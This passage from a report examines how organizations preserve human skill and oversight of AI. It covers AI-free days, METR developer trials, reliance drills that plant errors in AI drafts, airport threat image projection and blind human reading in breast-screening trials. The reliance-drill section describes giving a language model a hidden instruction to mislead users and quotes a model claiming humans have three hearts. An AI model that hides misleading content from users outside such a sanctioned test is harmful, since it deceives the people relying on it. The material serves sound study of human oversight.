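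In *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»*, a Russian radio commentary, Lubnina (2026) reports that BCG partners also recommend whole days without AI and compare them to school tests without a calculator. A teacher marks a school test, but BCG does not describe anyone marking the work from the bank's sessions or the hackathon. Lubnina adds that Dropbox, the file-storage company, is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles to protect staff from "cognitive atrophy". There is little reason to expect puzzles to keep a programmer good at debugging.

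### Whether people will work without AI

The best evidence on whether developers will accept working without AI comes from two trials by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR ran the trials to find out how much AI speeds up programming, so it needed developers to do some of their work without AI.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, randomly deciding whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. This is a problem for any exercise that relies on reflection. Experienced developers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up, so a team's notes about what felt faster on Play Day aren't enough to establish what was faster.

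The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reported that developers' reluctance to work without AI had made the trial's results unreliable. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks, to avoid doing them by hand. Some were also less likely to finish a task once they learned they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Another avoided submitting work that AI could do in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

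METR paid these developers and let them choose which tasks to submit. It had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably explains part of the reluctance, but METR thought the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI. It expected the problem to grow as AI improved, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

An AI-free Friday is an easier request because it takes up a fifth of the week instead of half, and an employer can require it. METR also thought that only a minority of developers and tasks were affected, and it suggested that shorter, more intense experiments might get better compliance. The trial still suggests a risk in letting people choose their own tasks. Developers held back the work they expected AI to help with most, and claims analysts might similarly save difficult files for Monday. The remaining work could make for a pleasant and productive Friday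 without exercising the skills that people have handed over to AI.

Some developers choose to practise without AI. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with Claude, the company's AI model. One engineer occasionally solved a problem by hand even when Claude could certainly do it, explaining, "It helps me keep myself sharp." Anthropic did not report how many engineers do this or test whether it works.

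Their colleagues disagreed about whether such practice is necessary. One admitted to losing skills but expected them to come back if needed. Another thought that worrying about getting rusty assumed coding would someday return to how it was before AI, and doubted that it would. Others worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision": using Claude well means supervising it, which takes the coding skills that may fade through using it. Lost skills may return quickly, but they would have to return before the AI's next serious mistake, and a supervisor without them may not notice the mistake.

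In the interviews, engineers tended to give Claude the boring tasks, and one said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. If people are free to choose what they do themselves, they will probably stay good at the parts of the job they enjoy, which may not include tracing an obscure fault through someone else's code.

### Employers that require AI and employers that cut it

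Developers who want a day without AI may work for employers that track how often they use it. Amazon aimed for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald. KPMG built a dashboard to track whether its US staff meet a 75% usage target, and Accenture reportedly told staff that promotion to top roles would require "regular adoption" of AI, according to *How 'confused' AI rollout hurts firms and baffles staff*. Some Amazon employees responded to the pressure by using AI for unnecessary tasks, Ars Technica reported in *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). In an interview for Dina's *‘ROI is an outcome’* (2026), Atlassian's head of people, Avani Prabhakar, called AI mandates a "very bad start".

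Whether an AI-free Friday conflicts with such a target depends on what the employer counts. If the target is weekly use, there is no conflict, because someone who used AI on Monday has already met it. But if the employer ranks staff by tokens used, a developer who skips AI every Friday is at a disadvantage, because she will use roughly a fifth fewer than her colleagues. Meta ranked 85,000 employees this way and highlighted the top 250, until it shut the ranking down in 2026.

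Other employers were cutting back by then, largely because of cost. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported in July that companies were changing their incentives to use AI as the bills arrived. By April, Uber had spent its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it found no clear link between AI spending and what it delivered, according to the Miami Herald. Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licences in one division. Kobie's *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated that neither the developer role* (2026) reported that by October Amazon was telling its engineers that not every task needs AI.

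This change makes an AI-free day easier to defend to a finance department. Managers may also worry less about the lost output now, because fewer developers report large time savings from AI. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes an Atlassian survey in which 26% of developers reported that AI saved them at least ten hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier.

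But cutting costs won't necessarily keep people in practice. Microsoft moved the affected engineers to another AI tool, GitHub Copilot, so they weren't working unassisted. And an employer that wants to save money will ask people to stop using AI where it adds least, often on simple tasks they can do quickly by hand. To maintain a skill, people also need to do some difficult tasks without AI.

### When agents wrote most of the code

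A team that uses AI only to complete lines of code can switch it off and carry on more slowly, because its members still know their own program. But much of the work now goes to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes software engineers as managers of Claude Code and asks how someone can manage work they are forgetting how to do.

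This happened quickly at Anthropic, according to company figures that are now more than a year old. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input in a session rose on average from 9.8 to 21.2, and the share of sessions spent building new features rose from 14% to 37%. One engineer estimated that more than 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code. Some people spent longer on tasks with Claude than without it, partly because they had to understand code they had not written.

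On an AI-free day, a developer in this position has to understand the code before she can change it, without the tool she would normally ask. In Anthropic's survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code and 55% used it every day for debugging. One engineer pointed out that debugging by hand used to involve reading a lot of code and documentation that didn't solve the problem but showed how the system worked. A developer who has skipped that reading for a year can't make up for it in one morning. The developers in METR's first trial had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which probably made working without AI much easier for them.

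A slow Friday is therefore hard to interpret. The developer may have become worse at programming, or she may be as good as ever but not know this code. She needs more practice if she has lost the skill, but if the code is unfamiliar, it would help more to give her time to read and document what the agents write while they are still available to explain it.

Atlassian's exception for work that would otherwise stop also covers much more work in such a team. If nobody can safely change the payment system without an agent, every task on that system is exempt, and Pause Day applies only to emails and documents. The telecommunications company's hackathon avoids this problem because its teams build something new, but in a real outage they would have to repair the system that customers already use.

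### Turning the day into a test of skill

Play and Pause Days already have part of what a test needs, because the same people do similar work with and without AI. The biggest change would be to have someone outside the group set the tasks in advance, including some difficult ones, instead of letting people choose their own. METR lists fixed tasks among the ways to improve its own experiments. The results also have to include unfinished tasks, or a developer who gives up on everything difficult will seem to be doing fine.

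All AI, including any review tool, has to stay off until the person hands in the work. Half the team should do Pause Day first, so that the order of the days doesn't distort the comparison. Someone who doesn't know which work involved AI should then mark all the work against a standard set beforehand.

A software team's AI-free day should include finding faults in code that its AI agents wrote, since the team would face that code in an outage, and in a small program that nobody on the team has seen. If people do well on the small program and badly on their own system, they can still program but lack knowledge of the system.

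A team that has relied on AI for two years probably has no record of how well its members worked before adopting it, so its first test can only provide a baseline. The team would need to repeat the test with new tasks of similar difficulty, perhaps every quarter, to see whether anyone is getting worse.

The facilitator would also have to tell people that this is a test, and some of them won't like it. BCG reports that when Salesforce introduced new evaluation frameworks alongside new technology, employees became anxious and their performance suffered. Keeping the scores out of pay and promotion decisions would probably help. Reporting only a team average would reassure people further, but it could hide the fact that one developer on a team of eight can no longer find a fault without AI.

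## Drills that plant errors in AI advice

A developer who does well on an AI-free day may still accept the AI's mistakes the next day. A reliance drill tests for this by leaving the tool on and putting a deliberate mistake into its advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed the drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and sketched how a hospital might run one. No organization appears to have published results from one since. The evidence on planted errors comes mostly from airports, which have long projected fake weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage.

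Hunter and colleagues call a person over-reliant if she follows AI advice on a problem that she would have solved better on her own. Someone who accepts a wrong answer that she would also have given herself isn't over-reliant, because she doesn't know the answer. To tell these two people apart, an organization needs to know how well each of them works without AI, as well as how she did in the drill.

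### The drill step by step

In the medical example, an AI assistant drafts replies to patients' emails. Doctors can edit a draft or send it unchanged, and a busy doctor may send it without reading it properly.

The hospital first decides what kind of mistake to test. Replies have to be quick, but Hunter and colleagues put accuracy first and assume that doctors reliably give sound medical information when they write replies themselves. Any error that could harm a patient's health therefore makes the AI draft worse than the doctor's own reply, so the drill needs only a small but important error. In jobs where a fast, roughly right answer is useful, managers have to judge how bad an error must be before it outweighs the time saved. Managers who can't judge this can plant errors of varying severity and see which ones staff miss.

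Next, someone has to create the faulty draft. A colleague could edit it by hand, but Hunter and colleagues think it is usually more efficient to give the language model a hidden instruction to mislead the user. When they tried this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, it wrote that the average human has three hearts and described what each one does. But the model may also add mistakes that nobody planned, and the hospital has to know exactly what is wrong with a draft to score the doctor fairly. In the example, only one draft in a thousand is faulty, so a clinician could easily approve each faulty draft before it is used.

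To protect patients, the email system could block outgoing messages during a drill, or alert the doctor as soon as she tries to send the faulty reply. Most patient emails aren't urgent, and doctors could suspend the drill for those that are. Hunter and colleagues add in a poster that managers could time drills so they don't interfere with critical tasks. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a training environment.

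A doctor who reports the planted error passes the drill, and one who tries to send the draft is flagged as possibly over-reliant on AI. A doctor who rejected every draft would pass every drill, so the hospital should also count how often she rejects sound ones.

The doctor learns of her mistake immediately. If she keeps failing, the hospital could send her on a course about checking AI output. If many doctors fail, it could add safeguards or, in an extreme case, remove the AI. Before blaming doctors for inattention, the hospital should look at their working conditions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, evidence, authority and expertise to judge AI output. A doctor with forty drafts to clear before lunch may fail because she doesn't have enough time, which a warning won't fix.

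### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose one of the insurer's claims concerns a house that had been empty for 75 days when a pipe burst. The policy excludes water damage after a house has been empty for 60 days, but the AI draft approves the claim because of a planted error that puts the limit at 90 days.

An analyst with twenty years' experience assesses ten files of this kind on an AI-off morning and gets nine right. The following month, with the AI on, she catches only four of ten planted errors, and the six she approves include the 90-day limit. A recruit who joined after the AI arrived catches eight of the ten because he looks up every figure in the draft. He gets three files right on the AI-off morning. With no draft to check, he doesn't think to ask how long the house was empty.

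The veteran needs to change how she reads drafts, and the recruit needs to learn how to assess a claim. If the insurer ran only AI-off drills, it would notice only the recruit's problem, and with only reliance drills it would notice only the veteran's.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that wrong AI advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These figures include no unaided readings, so the radiologists might have misrated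 some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions anyway.

In a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, published in October 2026, 416 participants judged an AI's answers on facts, bias and unsafe actions, some alone and some with an AI assistant. According to Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, people caught 36.7% of the wrong answers alone and 20.6% with assistance. Their overall accuracy changed little (62.5% alone, and 61.7% or 64.5% depending on the assistant), because the assistance made them better at judging correct answers. An employer that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the drop in errors caught. Staff who check AI output with a second AI tool, as many programmers now do, should therefore have that tool on during a reliance drill.

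### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat. Hofer and Schwaninger write that the system then shows her whether she found a projected item, missed one, or raised an alarm when it had projected nothing. UK regulations provide for its use on cabin baggage, and the defence technology company QinetiQ has supported the scheme for more than 20 years, according to the company's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

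The fakes also give screeners practice. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would otherwise never see one, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest test of whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items. They analysed about 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The system put a fake into 2.9% of bags. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' hit rates on the fakes with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Earlier evidence was weaker, with a modest correlation in one data set and none in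 another.

This is good evidence that planted threats can measure a real skill, but only if there are many of them. Before scores got close to the maximum, the airport needed about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

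The hospital in the email example would fall far short of these numbers. A doctor who handles 20 AI drafts a day for 225 days a year would see four or five faulty ones a year, so 100 drills would take more than 20 years. The number needed depends on how much doctors differ, but a handful of drills a year can't identify the over-reliant ones. Even a doctor who catches 80% of planted errors has about a two-in-three chance of missing at least one of five.

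Pooling the results would make the drill much more useful. With 200 doctors, the hospital would collect about 900 results a year, enough to estimate the share of planted errors its doctors catch to within roughly three percentage points. It could also see whether that share was falling. Doctors would still get immediate feedback, as screeners do, but the hospital shouldn't send anyone on a course because of one or two misses.

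The airport data don't show whether planted threats maintain screeners' skill. Hit rates rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners got better or because they came to recognize the fake images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which left many in use for a long time. The data also lack a comparison group of screeners who never saw planted threats.

The X-ray machines in the study had no automated explosive detection, so no machine was advising the screeners that a bag was safe. The results therefore support using planted threats to measure how well people search, but they provide little evidence about automation bias.

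### Whether planted errors are too easy

Screeners caught 79% of the real items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected items. A high drill score can therefore overstate how many real errors people would catch, even when it correctly shows who is better at catching them.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, looked for the reason by showing 600 projected images to 83 screeners. About one image in six had a visible flaw that made it look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to a neatly placed laptop and belt. Buser and colleagues, citing the same team's earlier work, put the share of unrealistic images at about a third. Without the flaws, the miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues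 left out images of simple bags, which a terrorist would presumably avoid, detection was about ten percentage points lower.

The same probably applies to documents. An analyst will find a wrong date more easily in a two-page claim than on page 40 of a medical history, so an insurer that plants errors only in short files will overestimate how well its analysts catch them.

The kind of error planted also matters. Hunter and colleagues would plant false statements, but AI drafts also omit information. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information was the main problem with tools that summarize patients' notes, and was harder to detect than invented facts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing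 that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. The omissions were probably less serious, since doctors writing by hand left out the same items 58% of the time.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. Between them, the AI systems caught 93, and all seven that they missed were deletions. People might do better, but a drill without deletions would leave out what is probably the harder kind of error to catch.

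Reusing the AI's past mistakes can make drills more realistic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record defects in AI-generated research and development work, along with whether a person reviewed the work and when the defect was found. An insurer could keep a similar log and plant the errors that reviewers had missed. The log would also provide a rough equivalent of the airport's covert tests. If analysts catch 90% of planted errors while serious real ones keep turning up after review, the planted errors are too easy. The log would still omit mistakes that nobody has found, which may be the most important ones.

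### Danger, deception and trust

A screener who misses a fake bomb lets nothing dangerous onto the plane, but a doctor who believes a false dose may repeat it on the phone or write it in a patient's record before she tries to send the email. Blocking the email therefore doesn't remove all the danger. The hospital could lower the risk further by planting errors only in replies to invented patients, though they would need convincing records. It could also run the drill in a separate test system, but then doctors would know it was a test and would probably read more carefully. Hunter and colleagues accept that organizations must trade realism against safety, and advise more caution where decisions are urgent or hard to reverse.

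Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no fake item was projected into it. At the airport they studied, a screener who found a fake had to inspect the bag again without it. A doctor who finds a planted error should likewise get the draft without that error and check it from the beginning, because the AI may also have made a real mistake.

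Deceiving staff is easier to defend if the employer tells them that drills take place and keeps only the timing secret. The airport's screeners knew their employer was monitoring them with projected images, and many office workers know theirs sends fake phishing emails. Some people will still resent it. Hunter and colleagues expect that drills could make staff anxious and that some doctors will reject the findings, so they want managers to explain the purpose beforehand and debrief people afterwards. Some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores, but a hospital with five results per doctor would have too few to do this fairly.

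Drills could also destroy trust that the tool deserves, as Bainbridge warned about artificial failures in industrial plants. Planting an error in one draft in a thousand would hardly change the tool's reliability. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1% of drafts, the drills would raise the rate to 1.1%. Doctors may react more strongly than this increase justifies and start rewriting good drafts or, as Hunter and colleagues suggest, switch to an AI tool on the internet that runs no drills. A hospital that wants more drill results from each doctor could hold an occasional session on a test system, with several errors planted in twenty drafts. This would be less realistic, but it would give doctors no reason to distrust the tool they use every day.

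### The trial that nobody seems to have run

Hunter and colleagues sketch a trial to test whether drills change behaviour. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI and another with it. The third would have the same AI help, but on one or two unscored questions the AI would give deliberately wrong advice, followed by feedback. If the third group then followed less of the AI's bad advice than the second, the drill would have worked. If the third group's overall score was lower, the students would probably have begun rejecting good advice as well.

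The trial would be cheap, and apparently no one has published results from one. It would measure a drill's effect only within the same hour, so a hospital would still need to find out whether doctors read more carefully a month later.

Some organizations may be doing something milder than planting errors. The Australian government offers a set of tabletop exercises, *Test your scenario*, in which a team talks through what it would do if an AI tool went wrong. The team can learn from this that nobody knows who is responsible for switching the tool off, but not which members would have signed a faulty draft.

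## Humans and AI working the same cases in breast screening and weather forecasting

In parallel human work, a person assesses the same real case as the AI without seeing its answer. This can expose errors that nobody predicted, whereas a reliance drill can only test for errors planted in advance. Breast screening is a good place to study parallel work because many countries already had two people read each X-ray before AI arrived.

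### Double reading

In European screening programmes, two specialists normally read each mammogram. In the strictest version, neither knows what the other decided. If both consider the mammogram normal, the woman gets a letter saying so. If either finds it suspicious, two or more radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall her for more images and perhaps a biopsy. UK centres call this step arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes one London centre that arbitrates only when the two readers disagree and another that reviews every proposed recall.

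Double reading works best when the readers make different mistakes. If two readers each miss 20 of every 100 cancers, both will miss the same cancer only about four times if their errors are unrelated, but 20 times if the second reader copies the first. Real pairs fall in between, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. Some programmes do not keep the two readings independent and let the second reader see the first one's decision, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

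The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes several ways of adding AI to double reading. The AI can act as an independent second reader. It can sort mammograms by risk to determine how many people, if any, read each one. It can also mark suspicious spots for human readers, who still make every decision. Some programmes combine these uses. A person works in parallel with the AI only when the AI is an independent second reader, and only if that person decides before seeing the AI's result. This section calls such a person a blind reader.

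### A Stockholm hospital where readers could not see the AI

The clearest example of parallel work is ScreenTrustCAD, a study that a Stockholm hospital ran from April 2021 to June 2022. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports its results for 55,581 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and an AI system from the South Korean company Lunit also read it. Neither radiologist could see the other's result or the AI's. If any of the three readings was suspicious, two radiologists, who could now see the AI's score and markings, discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman.

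Because both radiologists and the AI read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| Initial readers | Human readings | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | about 111,000 | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | about 55,600 | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 0 | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
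| Two radiologists and AI | about 111,000 | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 73 fewer women, with radiologists doing half as many initial readings. The gain in cancers found was 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 9%, so the true gain may be close to zero. But the study is good evidence that replacing one radiologist with the AI would not have lowered detection much. The radiologist and the AI sent 21% more cases to discussion than two radiologists did, which suggests that people and software find different things suspicious. The discussions removed most of the extra false alarms.

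No radiologist in the study worked as the only human reader. Each knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram, and might have read more carefully without that backup, or less carefully if she trusted the AI. The discussions would also have been different, because when the AI alone flagged a case, the people discussing it knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. With a single human reader, only one colleague would have looked.

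AI alone found only four fewer cancers than two radiologists and led to about half as many recalls, which weakens the argument for keeping a human reader for the sake of accuracy. Adding a radiologist who did not see the AI's results led to 15 more detected cancers and 695 more recalls than AI alone.

### MASAI, where readers saw the risk score

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on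 higher-risk images, but it hid the marks until the radiologists turned them on, which they were instructed to do only at the end of their own reading.

The radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other (5.0 per 1,000). They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the other, and nearly all the additional women recalled had cancer. They did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other.

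Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always an improvement. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds in women whose last mammogram seemed normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 18%, within the 20% limit the researchers had set. AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

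This is strong evidence that AI-supported reading is at least as accurate as reading by two people, but it isn't evidence about parallel work, because the radiologists saw the score. The researchers intended the score to make radiologists more hesitant to recall low-risk women and less likely to overlook a cancer in high-risk ones.

That influence can also lead radiologists to miss cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports an experiment with 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, radiologists correctly cleared 85% of the healthy women, up from 67%, but flagged only 78% of the cancers, down from 84%. The experiment differed from routine screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. Without AI, the radiologists in the experiment flagged 59% of the mammograms, while those who had originally read the same images in routine screening flagged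 34%. The AI therefore had more room than usual to reduce the number flagged.

Comparing MASAI's 29% gain in cancers detected with ScreenTrustCAD's 4% doesn't show that readers do better when they can see the AI's score, because the studies also used different AI products and different ways of assigning mammograms to readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, pools both with a Korean study but advises against using the pooled figure. In the Korean study, AI-STREAM, a single radiologist read each mammogram, and the detection rate was 5.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without.

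### The German and British programmes

The largest study so far, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany's national screening programme. The software tagged mammograms as "normal" if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If the radiologist first read one of these as unsuspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

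After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. They also recalled slightly fewer women when using AI (37.4 per 1,000 rather than 38.3). The adjustment matters because the radiologists chose when to use AI. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI.

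The safety net's sequence could be useful in other jobs, because the person commits to an answer before any AI alert appears. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses in the AI group. But the German readers weren't fully blind to the AI's assessment. The "normal" tags appeared in their worklists before they opened an image, so they could also infer something from a missing tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 on one with neither a tag nor an alert. Part of that difference must be because tagged images were easier to read, but readers may also have relaxed when they saw the tag.

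The UK has begun a larger national trial, EDITH, with a planned 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), listed it as recruiting in November 2025. According to the University of Warwick, the trial will last four years, a human expert will read every image, and people will settle the final decisions by arbitration. This counts as parallel work only if the expert decides before seeing the AI's result.

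### The saving that a blind reader gives up

How much work a screening programme adds or saves by keeping one blind reader depends on what it would do otherwise. Dembrower and colleagues calculate that, for every 100,000 women, replacing one of two radiologists with AI saves 100,000 readings and adds 1,562 discussions. They argue that the saving would still be considerable if a discussion took five times as long as a reading. On that assumption, the total work falls by 39%, from the equivalent of about 237,000 readings to 145,000.

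With no human readers before the discussion stage, the total would fall to about 28,000, a reduction of 88%. Keeping a blind reader gives up slightly more than half of the largest possible reduction. With the blind reader, the programme would find about 27 more cancers per 100,000 women, but would also recall about 1,220 more women who don't have cancer.

In a programme that worked like MASAI, at least one person would already read every mammogram, so the programme could get a blind reading of each one without adding any readings. It would only have to hide the AI score until the reader had decided. Each reading might take longer, however, and there is no way to tell from the trial whether readers would find as many cancers without the score.

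Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a German programme in which nobody reads the 56.7% of mammograms tagged "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Readings per 100 women would fall from 200 to about 87. If one radiologist instead read every mammogram blind, with AI as the other reader, there would be 100 readings. The programme would lose only about an eighth of the reduction, though the German software has not been tested in that role. A more cautious programme might keep two people reading the untagged mammograms and have one person read the tagged ones blind. This would take about 143 readings and lose half the reduction.

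The British figures show how much time extra arbitration can take. Warren and colleagues took past mammograms from two London centres and replaced the second reader with Google's AI in 45,602 cases. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in practice. Initial readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that already reviewed every recall and by 142% at the one that reviewed only disagreements. Warren and colleagues put the overall saving in reading time at 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, but their published counts give only about 34% under that assumption. The AI also couldn't process mammograms from 8.7% of the women originally selected, for reasons such as breast implants, so two people would still have to read those.

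All these savings exist because screening began with two human readers. The insurer's claims team had one analyst per file, so putting a blind analyst on every file would erase the whole saving in analysts' time. An organization like that would have to limit parallel work to a sample of its cases.

### Settling disagreements

When the Stockholm radiologists disagreed with the AI, the people discussing the case usually sided with the radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the share of women recalled was 57.2% when both radiologists but not the AI had flagged the mammogram, 38.6% when one radiologist and the AI had, 14.2% when only one radiologist had, and 4.6% when only the AI had.

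The radiologists may have dismissed the AI too readily. Dembrower and colleagues' totals imply that the AI alone flagged 1,898 women, of whom 87 were recalled and 19 had cancer. Cancer was therefore found in 22% of those recalled, compared with 15% of women recalled under ordinary double reading. This doesn't prove that the radiologists should have recalled more, because they presumably chose the most suspicious cases. But the study can't show how many of the other 1,811 women had cancer. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two radiologists had found nothing made those discussing the cases more likely to dismiss them.

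Warren and colleagues had more than three years of records after each mammogram, so they could see what happened to women like these. In 371 women, cancer was found only later, between screenings or at the next round. A human reader and the AI together had flagged about 124 of these women on the original mammogram, compared with about 51 for two human readers. After people reviewed the flagged cases in arbitration, only about 31 and 21 remained, so most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early was lost.

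The arbitrators correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, but they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. It is a little unfair to blame them for those 93. In 36 of the 84 cases that could be checked, the AI had marked the wrong place, so its alarm was correct only by luck. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with at least one spot that wasn't cancer. Many arbitrators could also compare earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, and a lump that hasn't changed in three years is less worrying.

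Giving the AI more authority would not necessarily solve this. MASAI's radiologists were instructed to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had recalled every woman in that group, they would have recalled many more healthy women. Warren and colleagues mention sending cases straight to recall when the AI is very confident, which would at least reduce the arbitrators' work.

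People could settle disagreements better if they knew how earlier ones had turned out, but screening shows them only some of these outcomes. When radiologists recall a woman, further tests soon show whether she has cancer. When they dismiss an alarm, they learn nothing unless a cancer appears later and somebody rechecks the old images. In the UK, the next routine mammogram is three years away. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's radiologists came to trust the AI more as they saw the results for women they had recalled, but the radiologists could not have learned from those results which alarms they had been wrong to dismiss.

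Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers about the AI's predictions and the eventual outcomes, though they did not test this. Every few months, a programme could send each reader a list of the cases where she and the AI had disagreed and a later diagnosis showed which was right. The German safety net would supply many disagreements to check, since radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Even a complete list would leave out the cancers that both the reader and the AI had missed. Finding those requires follow-up records or a second look at a sample of finished cases.

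### Nobody tested the readers' unaided skill

None of these screening studies tested whether radiologists became better or worse at reading without AI. They measured the accuracy of whole workflows.

ScreenTrustCAD came close to having a suitable test. The AI's threshold for raising an alarm stayed the same throughout, so the researchers could have used the AI as a fixed standard. If the radiologists reading blind had been getting worse, they would have found fewer and fewer cancers relative to the AI. Dembrower and colleagues compared the combinations of readers by calendar quarter and found no significant differences, but each quarter had only 32 to 73 cancers, too few to reveal a modest decline. The radiologists also saw the AI's results only in discussions, so they had little opportunity to become dependent on it. That is a good reason to expect blind reading to protect skill, but the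 study didn't measure that effect.

MASAI's data contain a faint hint of a decline in radiologists' performance without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group, and almost two-thirds of their readings were for the group without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting these results from the final totals gives roughly 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without among the last 26,000 women.

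Hernström and colleagues attribute the growing advantage of AI-supported reading to radiologists learning to use the software. A loss of unaided skill would also have widened the gap. However, the fall from 5.1 to 4.5 could easily be chance, because the 4.5 is based on fewer than about 60 cancers. The researchers could investigate further by tracking each radiologist's monthly results in the group without AI.

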